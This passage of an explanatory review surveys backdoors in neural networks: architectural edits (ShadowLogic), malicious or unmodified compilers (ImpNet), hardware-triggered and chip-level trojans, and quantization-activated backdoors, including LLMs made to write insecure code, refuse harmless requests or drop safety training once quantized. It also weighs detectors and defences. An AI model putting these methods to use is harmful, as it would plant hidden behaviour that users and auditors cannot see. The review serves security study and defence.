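This appears to be a mistake. Reese and colleagues identify round 15 as the question-answering round of August 2023, and Majurski (2023) announced its opening on 23 August in *nlp-question-answering-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*. The catalogue entry for the round's training data, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, describes question-answering models poisoned with a known trigger and does not mention altered graphs. Childress and colleagues also contradict themselves by writing elsewhere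 in the survey that TrojAI has not extensively tested architectural backdoors.

In the TrojAI report's chapter on lessons learned, Reese and colleagues include "even architectural modifications" among the kinds of trigger they sought to understand. But they also explain that they set such backdoors aside, and their list of 27 datasets has no entry for them. The programme may have looked at them informally, but there is no sign that it scored any detector on them.

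### Can people find the backdoor by reading the code?

Langford and colleagues ran a user study with 11 people from a university computer science department. Five were undergraduates, one was a graduate and five were doctoral students in fields related to machine learning. Childress and colleagues incorrectly call them "professional reviewers".

In the first task, the participants did not know that the study was about backdoors. They saw the Python code for two networks, had a minute to read each, and chose the one they preferred. In 36 of these comparisons, one network had a backdoor, and participants chose that network 12 times (33%).

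This result is weak evidence about backdoors, because the two networks in a pair were always different designs. Someone who chose a backdoored Swin Transformer over a clean MaxViT may just have liked the Swin Transformer better. Even when neither network had a backdoor, all ten participants who compared ViT and MobileNetV3 chose ViT. Participants mostly explained their choices by simplicity, coding style and familiarity. The few who noticed the backdoor's code usually dismissed it as a part of the network they didn't understand.

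For the second task, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor is and gave participants two minutes to look for one.

| Backdoored network | Times shown | Backdoor found |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

The participants found the backdoor in 37% of cases, and in about half of those they were not confident. (The paper prints the total as 10, but its rows and its percentage both give 11.) They saw clean networks 25 times and suspected something harmless in 10 of those. They most often suspected a standard piece of code that downloads pretrained weights.

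Participants found some backdoors far more often than others, succeeding in 8 of 11 attempts on ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 but in only 3 of 19 on the other four networks. GoogLeNet's backdoor reads only the network's outputs, so there is no odd connection from the input image to notice. The Swin Transformer's backdoor relies on variable names that look identical on screen but use letters from different alphabets, so the code does not do what it appears to do. The code editor displayed a warning about the unusual characters, but five of the six participants still missed the backdoor.

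Langford and colleagues describe these results as anecdotal because the sample was too small for statistical tests. The study also doesn't test TrojAI's argument, since nobody had a trusted copy of the network to compare with. With a trusted copy, an ordinary file-comparison tool would show the few lines that a backdoor adds, and the reviewer would only have to decide whether they were suspicious. That should be much easier than finding them among hundreds or thousands of others in two minutes, but the study doesn't measure how often people would get it right.

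### Language models as reviewers

In January 2024, Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored networks to two chatbots, Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They asked each chatbot three questions, ranging from a general one about whether anything looked suspicious to one that explained architectural backdoors and included an example.

Bard identified three of the six backdoors with each of the first two questions and two with the third. Several of its other answers would have helped an expert to find the backdoor. GPT-3.5 identified one backdoor across all its attempts. The paper's claim that language models outperform people is therefore true only of Bard, whose lead over the participants' 37% is small for a test on six networks. When asked the general question about two clean networks, Bard also wrongly flagged five harmless components in one and four in the other.

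That test is now almost three years old, and current models are far better at reading code. They would probably find more of these backdoors, though an attacker could also use those models to hide backdoors better.

### ShadowLogic: editing the finished model

An attacker can avoid source-code review by changing the model after it has been exported. The security company HiddenLayer announced a technique for doing this, called ShadowLogic, in *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (October 2024). The demonstrations used ONNX, a common file format that stores a model's computation graph together with its weights. The attacker opens the file and adds operations to the graph, without any training or access to the original code.

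HiddenLayer did this to three kinds of model. The first was ResNet, an image classifier, which labelled all 11 test photographs as a type of fish once they contained a red square. The second was YOLO, which finds objects in video. Its backdoor checked the model's own detections, and when a person and a cup appeared together, it deleted the detection of the person. An attacker can activate this kind of trigger without editing the image, for example by holding a cup.

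The third was Phi-3, a small language model, which produced a fixed sentence whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. This backdoor was harder to build because a language model writes one token at a time and processes the whole prompt only at the start. The backdoor therefore had to record that the trigger had appeared, which it did by marking some of the stored values that the model carries from one token to the next.

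HiddenLayer asserted in its original announcement that such backdoors survive fine-tuning, but published supporting measurements only later, in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025). Ring and Divyanshu used a small classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a person. They made one version with a backdoor in the graph and another by fine-tuning on poisoned data, then fine-tuned both on clean data. The graph backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images before and after the clean fine-tuning, while the poisoned version's success rate fell from 73.8% to 35.7%.

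The poisoned backdoor's effect had probably disappeared, although Ring and Divyanshu describe it as more than halved. The original model, which had no backdoor, scored 36.2% on the same measure, presumably because it often missed people anyway. The poisoned backdoor was also weak to begin with, so this comparison is less demanding than the earlier ones by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, though it gives the same result.

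Childress and colleagues overstate the evidence here too. They write that ShadowLogic survived full retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but HiddenLayer's demonstration includes no such test. They also credit Langford and colleagues with a 96.2% attack success rate after retraining on ImageNet. That figure does not appear in Langford and colleagues' paper, whose main experiments used the much smaller CIFAR-10.

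The graph backdoor in the person classifier is easy to see because it adds three branches from the input, one for each colour channel, to a graph that was originally a single chain of operations. HiddenLayer's own scanner flagged it, but this was one undisguised backdoor in a tiny network. Schulz and colleagues made the added operations in their language models resemble standard ones to make them harder to spot. The disguised backdoor removed the model's safeguards with an attack success rate of over 60%.

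### What do the scanners' warnings mean?

Security companies now look for such backdoors in model files shared online. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks models on Hugging Face. Its newer checks include one for architectural backdoors in TensorFlow models, according to *4M Models Scanned*, Protect AI's report on the first six months of that work. Guardian has a similar check for ONNX files.

Childress and colleagues report that Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions and raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models. These totals cover every threat that Guardian looks for, including files that run hidden code when loaded, although the paper's introduction reads as if all the warnings concerned architectural backdoors.

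Guardian marked SoccerTwos.onnx, one of the files with an architectural warning, as "suspicious". Childress and colleagues acknowledge that no public analysis has shown that the flagged branches can be triggered. But elsewhere they describe Protect AI's findings as the first confirmed cases of backdoors added during export, and they cite a warning code as evidence. The page for that code, Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-ONNX-200*, explains in general terms how an architectural backdoor behaves but doesn't document an attack.

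The same code is listed for other models in Palo Alto Networks' public database. In October 2024 it was listed for two more small game-playing agents, *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids*. Their graphs may share some harmless feature of the software that exported them. *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records that the scanner flagged a model in the chipmaker NVIDIA's repository in July 2026. A false alarm seems more likely than a backdoor there, but a reader cannot tell because the entry identifies no trigger.

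False alarms are hard to avoid because ordinary networks can contain the same structures. JFrog's description of a similar warning, *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*, mentions hidden layers that activate under certain conditions and paths that bypass the main computation, but many legitimate designs also have shortcuts and conditional steps. Langford and colleagues found that part of YOLOv5, a widely used and benign object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor when drawn as a graph.

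Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* advises users who get such a warning to look at the graph in Netron, a free viewer, or to contact the model's creator. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the decision to a human reviewer. Measuring how often Guardian is right would require a large set of models whose architectures are known to be clean or backdoored. TrojAI built such sets for backdoors in the weights.

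### Defences

The most direct defence, and the one TrojAI's organisers had in mind, is to compare the model with a trusted reference. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep the original specification and use software to check the exported graph against it.

The comparison has to include every operation. Langford and colleagues show that their logic-gate backdoor does not appear in the summary PyTorch can print of a network's main building blocks. One popular drawing tool has the same weakness because it shows only components with weights. Source code includes the operations, but lookalike letters can disguise them. The computation graph is the safest thing to compare, and Langford and colleagues advise checking it after all optimisation has finished. Optimisation merges and rearranges operations, so even a graph without a backdoor may differ from its reference. Comparison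 does not help when a design is new, or when the published design is itself vulnerable, as with the architectures that Pang and colleagues found by automated search.

A defender without a reference can still narrow the search. A backdoor built to survive retraining has to read data whose meaning retraining doesn't change, such as the input image or the final outputs, so Langford and colleagues suggest tracing where those data go and ignoring the rest. This is less useful for a pretrained model, because an attacker who has the weights can work out what the values in the middle layers mean.

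A stricter policy is to reject any network that applies several fixed operations in a row, since logic gates are built that way. Some legitimate designs do this too, so the defender would need a list of exceptions.

Sandboxing is meant to disable a backdoor without finding it. The defender adds a small trainable layer before the model and another after it, and trains them to keep the model accurate. The first layer slightly changes every image, so the attacker's exact pattern no longer reaches the detector. Langford and colleagues report that this disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy. The backdoor remains, though, and some other input might activate it. Sandboxing would probably not stop HiddenLayer's person-and-cup backdoor, because any layer that lets the model recognise objects accurately will also let it recognise a cup.

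If a scan finds a suspicious branch, the defender can remove it. If the branch's trigger detector outputs exactly zero on clean inputs, removing the branch doesn't change how the model handles them. Removal is harder when the backdoor shares layers with the main network or is spread over several places. Childress and colleagues advise repeating the process until the attack success rate falls to zero, but a defender can't measure that rate without knowing the trigger. They also report that removing the checkerboard branch cut attack success from 100% to 2%. Their survey has errors elsewhere, so that figure needs to be confirmed against the original experiment.

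Langford and colleagues consider the best protection to be provenance, a verifiable record of where every part of a model came from, including its architecture and the tools that built it. They cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who argued that checking a program's source code is not enough, because a compromised compiler can add a backdoor while translating it. A digital signature can prove who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but the publisher's own compiler could still have added a backdoor before the model was signed.

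## Can an ordinary compiler turn a clean model into a backdoored one?

Ken Thompson's warning about compilers applies to neural networks too, because many models pass through a compiler before anyone uses them. A deep learning compiler turns a model built in a framework such as PyTorch into a program that runs quickly on a particular chip. In the trojan detection benchmarks, detectors scan models before this step.

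An attacker can tamper with a compiler so that it adds a backdoor to clean models. An attacker can also publish a model whose backdoor does nothing until an official, unmodified compiler has compiled the model.

### Why compiling a model changes its outputs slightly

A compiler first simplifies the model's computation graph. It often fuses several operations into one so that the chip doesn't have to store and reload intermediate results. It then translates the remaining operations into instructions for the chip and divides the work among its cores.

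Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of fusion. The original model computes:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

The compiler works out the constants in advance and replaces the formula with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of each operation, so a different sequence of operations can give a slightly different answer.

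Even the order of additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4.

- For (a + b) + c, the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again gives 100.4, which rounds to 100.
- For a + (b + c), the first sum is 0.8. Adding it to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A layer of a neural network may add thousands of products for each output, and the compiler chooses the order that runs fastest.

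Compiling a model normally changes its outputs very slightly. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, for a CPU and for a GPU, and compared the classifiers' outputs on 100 images before and after compiling. The outputs always changed, but by no more than about a millionth, and no image got a different label.

The paper distinguishes three standards for compilers. "Semantic equivalence" means that the compiled model gives the same output numbers as the original for every possible input. "Decision equivalence" requires only the same label for every possible input. "Observable decision equivalence" requires the same label only for the inputs that somebody has tested. The compilers failed semantic equivalence but met observable decision equivalence. Testing cannot establish decision equivalence because nobody can test every input. A compiled model can therefore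 pass every test and still contain a backdoor if the trigger is not among the tested inputs.

Compilers also have ordinary bugs, which can do more damage than rounding. InfoQ (2025) reports that a hidden bug in a compiler for Google's TPU chips affected requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. There was no attacker. Other faults occurred at the same time, and Anthropic said the confusing mix of user reports didn't point to a single cause.

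### ImpNet: a compiler that adds the backdoor

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) modified TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, to insert a backdoor into the models it compiles. The compiler adds operations that check each input for a trigger and, if they find it, replace the model's answer with the attacker's. The developer's training data, source code, architecture and weights are clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor. Retraining does not help either, because the compiler adds the backdoor again when the developer compiles the retrained model.

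The attacker could get this code to a victim by three routes:

- distributing a model that is already compiled
- distributing the compiler as a finished program, which few users would audit
- contributing code to a genuine compiler project, for example to support a new chip, and hoping that the reviewers miss the backdoor

The trigger can be much subtler than a sticker, because the compiler can add any test the attacker chooses. For images, Clifford and colleagues used a 300-bit code, hidden in a 10-by-10-pixel patch as colour changes too small to see. For text, they used the spacing between repeated words or characters. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

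The paper describes the backdoor as undetectable to a defender who can only submit inputs and read the answers. This is true of the image version, because nobody can try 2^300 patterns. The text trigger has only about 22 bits, or 4.8 million possibilities by the paper's calculation. That is enough to keep the trigger from appearing by accident, and a search of Wikipedia found no match. But a defender who knew the scheme could plausibly try all 4.8 million possibilities on a small model.

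### Can a defender scan the compiled program?

The ImpNet backdoor is present in the compiled program, so a defender could look for it there. Clifford and colleagues tried this on a compiled version of BERT, using Ghidra, a free tool that translates machine code back into something closer to source code. The program had the same top-level structure as a clean version, but one function of about 12,000 lines had grown by about 600, which included the backdoor's checks. The whole program was several tens of thousands of lines long.

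The names of three added functions suggested their purpose. An attacker who supplies a compiled model could remove those names, and this would not look strange because 114 functions in the program already lacked meaningful names. Clifford and colleagues conclude that finding such a backdoor is intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows exactly how the attack works.

The search should be easier for a defender with a trusted copy of the same compiler, who could recompile the model with the same settings and compare the two programs. This doesn't help if the only available copy of the compiler is the suspect one, or if a supplier provides a compiled model without the original.

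Clifford and colleagues consider several other defences:

- **Running the model twice.** The defender gives the model each input once as it is and once with a little random noise, which should destroy the trigger. A completely different answer suggests a backdoor. This doubles the cost, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise.
- **Compiling each layer separately.** The compiler then never sees the model's input and output together, so it cannot connect them directly. But it could make each layer pass the trigger on to the next.
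- **Auditing the compiler's source code.** Automatic tools look for programming errors, and the backdoor contains none, so someone would have to read the code line by line. This protects only users whose compiler comes from the audited code.

They consider none of these reliable. For safety-critical uses, they advise rejecting compiled models from other people, as well as proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

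### A prepared model and an unmodified compiler

The attack by Chen and colleagues uses unmodified official compilers, so auditing the compiler would not stop it. The attacker uploads a model to a public site. The victim downloads it, checks its accuracy, scans it for backdoors and finds nothing wrong. The victim then compiles the model for use, and only the compiled version responds to the trigger.

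Compilation changes a model's outputs by a millionth or less, but a backdoor has to change the label. Chen and colleagues solve this problem using activation functions, the steps in a network that pass on some values and block others. If an internal value is extremely close to the cutoff, a tiny rounding difference can determine whether it passes. They prepare the model so that the trigger brings certain values this close to the cutoff. Rounding then leaves those values blocked in the original model but lets them through in the compiled one. The later layers learn to output the attacker's label when the values get through.

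They tested six image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM, and ONNX Runtime, each on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics card. The ranges below cover all six combinations of compiler and hardware.

| Network | Number of labels | Attack success before compilation | Attack success after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 10 | 10.39–10.80% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 10 | 9.74–9.98% | 100% |
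| ResNet18 | 100 | 1.26–1.45% | 99.99–100% |
| VGG19 | 100 | 0.97–1.05% | 99.94–99.98% |
| ResNet34 | 200 | 0.59–1.86% | 99.88–100% |
| ResNeXt29 | 200 | 0.60–1.07% | 96.64–100% |

Before compilation, the trigger worked about as often as chance. After compilation, its success rate was 100% in 20 of the 36 combinations and close to 100% in the rest, though the paper's abstract gives it simply as 100%. On clean images, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so a developer who compared them on ordinary data would see nothing unusual. The prepared models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a victim would have no clean version to compare them with.

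Four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. The trigger has no effect until the model is compiled, so a detector that looks for inputs with unusual effects cannot find it beforehand. None of the four uses the kind of weight analysis that won the 2022 challenge. Preparing the model for the attack does change its weights, but whether that change is detectable is an open question.

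Chen and colleagues also did not run the detectors on the compiled models, where the backdoor is active. Neural Cleanse would be hard to use on them because it needs gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, and compiled models usually lack the code to compute gradients. MNTD could run because it needs no gradients from the suspect model, but its queries would probably miss the trigger, as with an architectural backdoor.

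Testing with a different compiler may not reveal the backdoor either. Some backdoors also worked under compilers the attacker had not prepared the model for, but Chen and colleagues could make a backdoor work in only one setting. One model had an attack success rate of 99.79% with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card, and no more than 10.80%, roughly chance, in the other five combinations of compiler and hardware. A defender therefore needs to test the exact version they will deploy.

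### "Natural triggers" in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for similar behaviour in models that nobody had prepared for an attack. They compiled 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face with PyTorch's compiler and reported "natural triggers" in 31 of them.

These triggers come from near-ties between labels. A classifier scores each label and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose an image scores 7.3000001 for "lynx" and 7.3000000 for "tabby cat". If compilation lowers the first score or raises the second by two ten-millionths, the label changes. Such close scores are rare in ordinary photographs, so the researchers adjusted images until the top two scores were almost equal, then checked whether the compiled model chose a different label. When it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values, as long as the label still changed at least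 80% of the time, and kept the remaining pixels as the "trigger".

This is quite different from a planted backdoor, whose trigger is small, works on almost any image and leads to a label that the attacker chose. The natural triggers are large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of a standard 224 by 224 image. The label also changes only between two that the model already considered almost equally likely, so the new label may not be much worse than the old one. Someone who can alter half an image has easier ways to fool a classifier.

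Every classifier has inputs on which two labels nearly tie, so compilation will probably change some labels. The 80% threshold is harder to explain, because changing thousands of pixels would normally disturb such a close tie. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the figure of 31. For now, it is evidence that compilers can change popular models' decisions on specially made images, not that the models contain backdoors.

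### Defences against the prepared model

Chen and colleagues first tried to defend against the attack by fine-tuning the model before compiling it. This reduced attack success from 100% to 24.43% for the ConvNet and 18.39% for VGG16, where chance is about 10%, and from 99.99% to 4.78% for ResNet18, where chance is about 1%. They call this insufficient because the trigger still works more often than chance. But fine-tuning does stop the attack most of the time, probably because even small changes to the weights move the internal values away from the cutoff. Natural triggers remained after fine-tuning, as one would expect of near-ties.

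Chen and colleagues also considered formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a compiler's changes are correct. Existing tools cover a limited set of changes and look for logical errors, not rounding differences, so a compiler could pass and still activate the backdoor. They leave developing a suitable tool to future work.

Verifying the model has a similar weakness. Some programs try to prove that no small change to an image can alter its label. In 2020, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* showed that rounding could invalidate such proofs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors triggered by the computing environment. Their classifier of handwritten digits was normally 98.11% accurate. When run in PyTorch on a graphics card, one version kept that accuracy for batches of ten images but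 fell to 0.11% for single images, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

Szász and colleagues found that every verifier they tested missed a backdoor that depended on numerical precision, because the verifiers analysed either an ideal network with exact arithmetic or one with a different precision from the deployed version. They think reliable proofs are possible if the verifier follows the same order of operations and rounding rules as the deployed model. That is difficult on a shared server. Thinking Machines explains that the batch size varies with the number of people using the server, which can change the order of operations.

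### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

Rounding also differs between chips. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same calculation on two NVIDIA graphics cards. The exact answer is 1, but the A100 gave 0.99999994 and the H100 gave 0.99999905. They used such differences to make a model classify a chosen image correctly on one card and incorrectly on another. A company might therefore be unable to reproduce the error on its development machines.

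This attack worked in at least 94% of attempts on average for every pair of cards whose results differed at all. It is more limited than the compiler attack because it affects only images the attacker selected in advance, and the success rate fell as the attacker added more images. A single step of fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate to 6% or less, but changing the batch size was not a reliable defence.

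An attacker can also build the backdoor into the chip, an idea that *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added a hidden circuit to the design of a commercial AI accelerator. As a traffic-sign model's weights enter the chip, the circuit replaces 30 of them, or 0.069%. The altered model then classifies a stop sign with the trigger as a right-of-way sign. The model file never changes, so scanning it for backdoors or checking its digital signature reveals nothing.

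The circuit made the accelerator only 0.24% larger and no slower. Buyers cannot easily look for it by comparing the chip with a clean version, because none exists if the attacker is the chip's designer or supplier. But the attacker must first tamper with the chip's design or manufacture, then obtain the model that the victim runs on it and load the 30 replacement weights into the deployed device. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic mainly for governments and large multinational companies.

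## How does quantization switch on a hidden backdoor?

Chen and colleagues' compiler attack could use only rounding differences of about a millionth. Quantization deliberately rounds far more coarsely, storing a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. A language model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

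Publishers often leave quantization to the people who use their models. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that has no working backdoor at full precision, meaning with its weights as released, but acquires one when someone quantizes it. A detector that scans the released file therefore examines a different model from the one that will run.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest kind of quantization chooses a step size s, divides each weight w by it and rounds the result to the nearest whole number:

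q = round(w / s)

The computer stores each weight as a whole number q and uses q × s in place of the original weight, where s is the step size. Suppose the weights in a layer run from −1.27 to 1.27. With 8 bits, q ranges from −127 to 127, so the step is 0.01. A weight of 0.1234 is stored as 12, which the network uses as 0.12. With 4 bits, q ranges only from −7 to 7, so the step is about 0.18. The same weight is stored as 1, which the network uses as 0.18.

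On the 8-bit grid, every weight between 0.115 and 0.125 rounds to 12, so nobody can recover the original value from the quantized network. Because every weight has such a range, a huge number of full-precision networks round to the same quantized one.

Those networks can behave differently. Each weight can move only a little within its range, but a layer adds up thousands of products, so many small shifts that push a total the same way can change the network's answer. A coarser grid makes the ranges wider. In this example, they are 18 times as wide at 4 bits as at 8.

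The step size usually depends on the largest weight in the layer, so an attacker who wants to keep the quantization grid fixed must not change that weight.

### A backdoor with two weights

A toy version of the traffic-sign classifier shows how an attacker can use this. Its input x is 1 for a stop sign and 0 for a speed-limit sign, and its input t is 1 if the attacker's sticker is on the sign and 0 if it isn't. The network computes w₁x + w₂t and outputs "stop" if the result is above 0.5 and "speed limit" otherwise. Its user will round the weights w₁ and w₂ to whole numbers.

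| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Stop sign | Stop sign with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's first version (1.8, −2.1) | 1.8, "stop" | −0.3, "speed limit" |
| The version the attacker publishes (2.4, −1.6) | 2.4, "stop" | 0.8, "stop" |
| Either version after rounding (2, −2) | 2, "stop" | 0, "speed limit" |

The attacker first trains an ordinary backdoored network, here with weights of 1.8 and −2.1. They then work out how far each weight can move without rounding to a different number. The first can be between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second between −2.5 and −1.5. They then retrain the network to read signs with stickers correctly. Whenever a training step pushes a weight out of its range, they move it back to the nearest edge.

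The published version passes every test at full precision. Even a buyer who knows about the sticker and tries it will see the network read the sign correctly. Trigger inversion should also fail, because the sticker doesn't change the answer yet. When the buyer rounds the weights, the rounding undoes the attacker's final stage of training and the original backdoor returns.

### Image classifiers

Researchers demonstrated this on real image classifiers in 2021. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, used a single round of training with several goals. The network had to classify ordinary images correctly and ignore the trigger at full precision, while quantized copies of it had to obey the trigger. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

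| Network | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

A tenth of the test images already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so a rate of about 10% means that the trigger does nothing. Before quantization, the backdoor is therefore well hidden in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but partly visible in VGG16, where 8-bit quantization barely strengthens it. VGG16 can still be vulnerable at 8 bits, though. On a dataset of photographs in 200 classes, its rate rose from 0.4% at full precision to 99.4% at 8 bits.

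Checking accuracy after quantization would not reveal the attack. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered the backdoored MobileNetV2's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92.3% to 79.8%, but a clean MobileNetV2 fell further, to 66.8%. The other two backdoored networks were also more accurate than their clean counterparts at 4 bits, probably because their training had included quantized copies.

In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) tried a similar single round of training and found it unstable because the goals conflict. They switched to the two stages of the toy example, first planting a normal backdoor and then hiding it while keeping the rounded weights and the step sizes fixed. Their main target was TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and small devices, which ran on more than four billion mobile devices by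 2020.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack with three networks on each of three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Across the nine combinations, the trigger worked on 0.2% to 1.0% of images before quantization and on 98.8% to 100% afterwards. The attack also worked when models prepared for one of TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit modes were quantized in two others. With PyTorch Mobile, a rival toolkit, quantization raised attack success from 0.7% to 99.5%. Ma and colleagues reported the attack to Google, whose team confirmed that adjusting TensorFlow Lite would not prevent it, because the weakness comes from post-training quantization in general.

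The attack in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) was less reliable. They used PyTorch's 8-bit quantization and trained each network five times, with a different target class each time. Average attack success after quantization ranged from 73.9% to 99.9% across the six combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average was 80.0% with a standard deviation of 37.2 points, which is consistent with four nearly perfect runs and one failure. An attacker can discard the failed networks before publishing.

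These toolkits also round the values that pass between layers, choosing the step size by running the model on sample images. The attacker doesn't know which images the user will choose. When Tian and colleagues used photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the training data, average attack success fell to 56.5% in the worst case. The attack by Ma and colleagues stayed above 99% in a similar test, probably because it depends closely on the rounded weights.

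An attacker can sometimes plant the backdoor without supplying the finished model. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their changes to a central server. Hong and colleagues simulated this with 100 participants, five of them malicious. After about 350 rounds of attack, the trigger worked 81% of the time in the 4-bit version of the shared model, but less than 20% of the time at full precision.

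### What detectors found before and after quantization

Tian and colleagues ran two of the detectors described earlier, MNTD and Neural Cleanse. They also made their backdoors harder to find by training each full-precision network to imitate a clean one. MNTD, which judges a network by its answers to a few queries, had these AUROC scores on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Ordinary backdoor | Prepared network at full precision | Prepared network after quantization |
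|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 60% | 49% | 89% |
| ResNet-18 | 96% | 77% | 99% |
| MobileNet | 99% | 87% | 100% |

Quantization makes the backdoor much easier to detect, but even at full precision, MNTD's scores of 77% and 87% are well above chance, so the preparation left some trace in the networks' outputs. With a threshold that flagged no more than one clean network in ten, MNTD would have caught 68% of the prepared MobileNets. Each score for the prepared networks comes from only five backdoored and ten clean networks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

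Neural Cleanse did worse on the same three networks. Its AUROC was 80% to 100% for ordinary backdoors but 48% to 60% for the prepared networks at full precision. Tian and colleagues did not run it on the quantized networks, because Neural Cleanse searches by making small adjustments, and rounding hides their effect.

On traffic signs, without the imitation step, MNTD's AUROC was between 5% and 31%, which means that it rated most backdoored networks as less suspicious than clean ones. Tian and colleagues then trained clean networks for quantization, and MNTD gave those unusually low scores too. The low scores apparently came from training for quantization, which MNTD's own example networks had not undergone.

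Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their nine prepared networks before and after quantization. At full precision, it found no backdoor in eight of them and flagged the ninth for the wrong labels. After quantization, it flagged only four of the nine, although the trigger was a plain square that it should handle well. The paper's table and text differ on which four. Neural Cleanse also missed some of the same backdoors before the attackers had hidden them, so the misses are partly due to the detector itself.

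MNTD failed on these quantized networks, though it succeeded on those of Tian and colleagues. Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the output format, because their quantized networks return whole numbers from −128 to 127, while MNTD is designed for continuous scores. If they are right, training MNTD on quantized example networks might fix the problem.

None of these studies tested the kind of weight analysis that won the 2022 challenge. It could plausibly work, since the attacker has pushed many weights away from the values that normal training would give them. In the closest test, Hong and colleagues compared how sharply the loss curves around a network's weights, a measure that some TrojAI detectors use. The curvature was higher in most of the attacked networks but lower in at least one, so they concluded that curvature alone could not detect the attack. A classifier that combined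 it with other statistics might do better.

### Language models

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended the attack to language models. It covers three simple formats, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, that users can apply with popular software when they load a model. Each format divides the weights into blocks, scales each block and rounds every weight to the nearest value on a fixed list. Because the rule is fixed, the attacker can calculate exactly how far each weight can move without rounding to a different value, as in the toy example.

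Many people use a more complicated format, GGUF, which is the file format of llama.cpp and ollama, two programs for running language models on personal computers. In its most widely used versions, known as k-quants, the quantizer tests several grid step sizes and offsets for each group of 16 or 32 weights and keeps the combination with the smallest rounding error. Changing one weight can therefore shift the grid for the other weights in its group, so the attacker can no longer calculate exact ranges.

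Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that approximate ranges are enough. They let each weight move only between its original value and the value it rounds to. This reduces the rounding error, so the quantized result usually stays the same. They also froze the weights that most influence the quantization grids.

These ranges are narrow. In the toy example, the first weight could move only from 1.8 to 2.0 and the second from −2.1 to −2.0, which is too little to hide the backdoor. But a language model has billions of weights, so the small movements add up.

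Egashira and colleagues tested three models, nine k-quant formats and three kinds of bad behaviour. In one version of the attack, a single released model targeted all nine formats at once. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters:

| Behaviour | Original model | Prepared model at full precision | Prepared model, range over nine formats | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
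| Code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3–44.4% | 88.7 points |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% | 30.1 points |
| Answers that mention a chosen brand | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% | 85.0 points |

The first row is the most worrying. At full precision, the prepared model writes safer code than the original and does about as well on general ability tests, so someone comparing the two would have good reason to choose it. After quantization to any of the formats, more than half of its code contains a security flaw. The refusal attack is much weaker, but it still makes the model refuse a quarter of harmless requests, which is enough to make it a poor product.

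In a further experiment, Egashira and colleagues prepared four small chat models so that quantization would remove their safety training and make them easy to "jailbreak", or get to comply with harmful requests. At full precision, jailbreak attempts succeeded 0% to 14.7% of the time, close to the rates for the original models. After 4-bit quantization, they succeeded 92.0% to 93.7% of the time for three of the models and 75.0% for the fourth.

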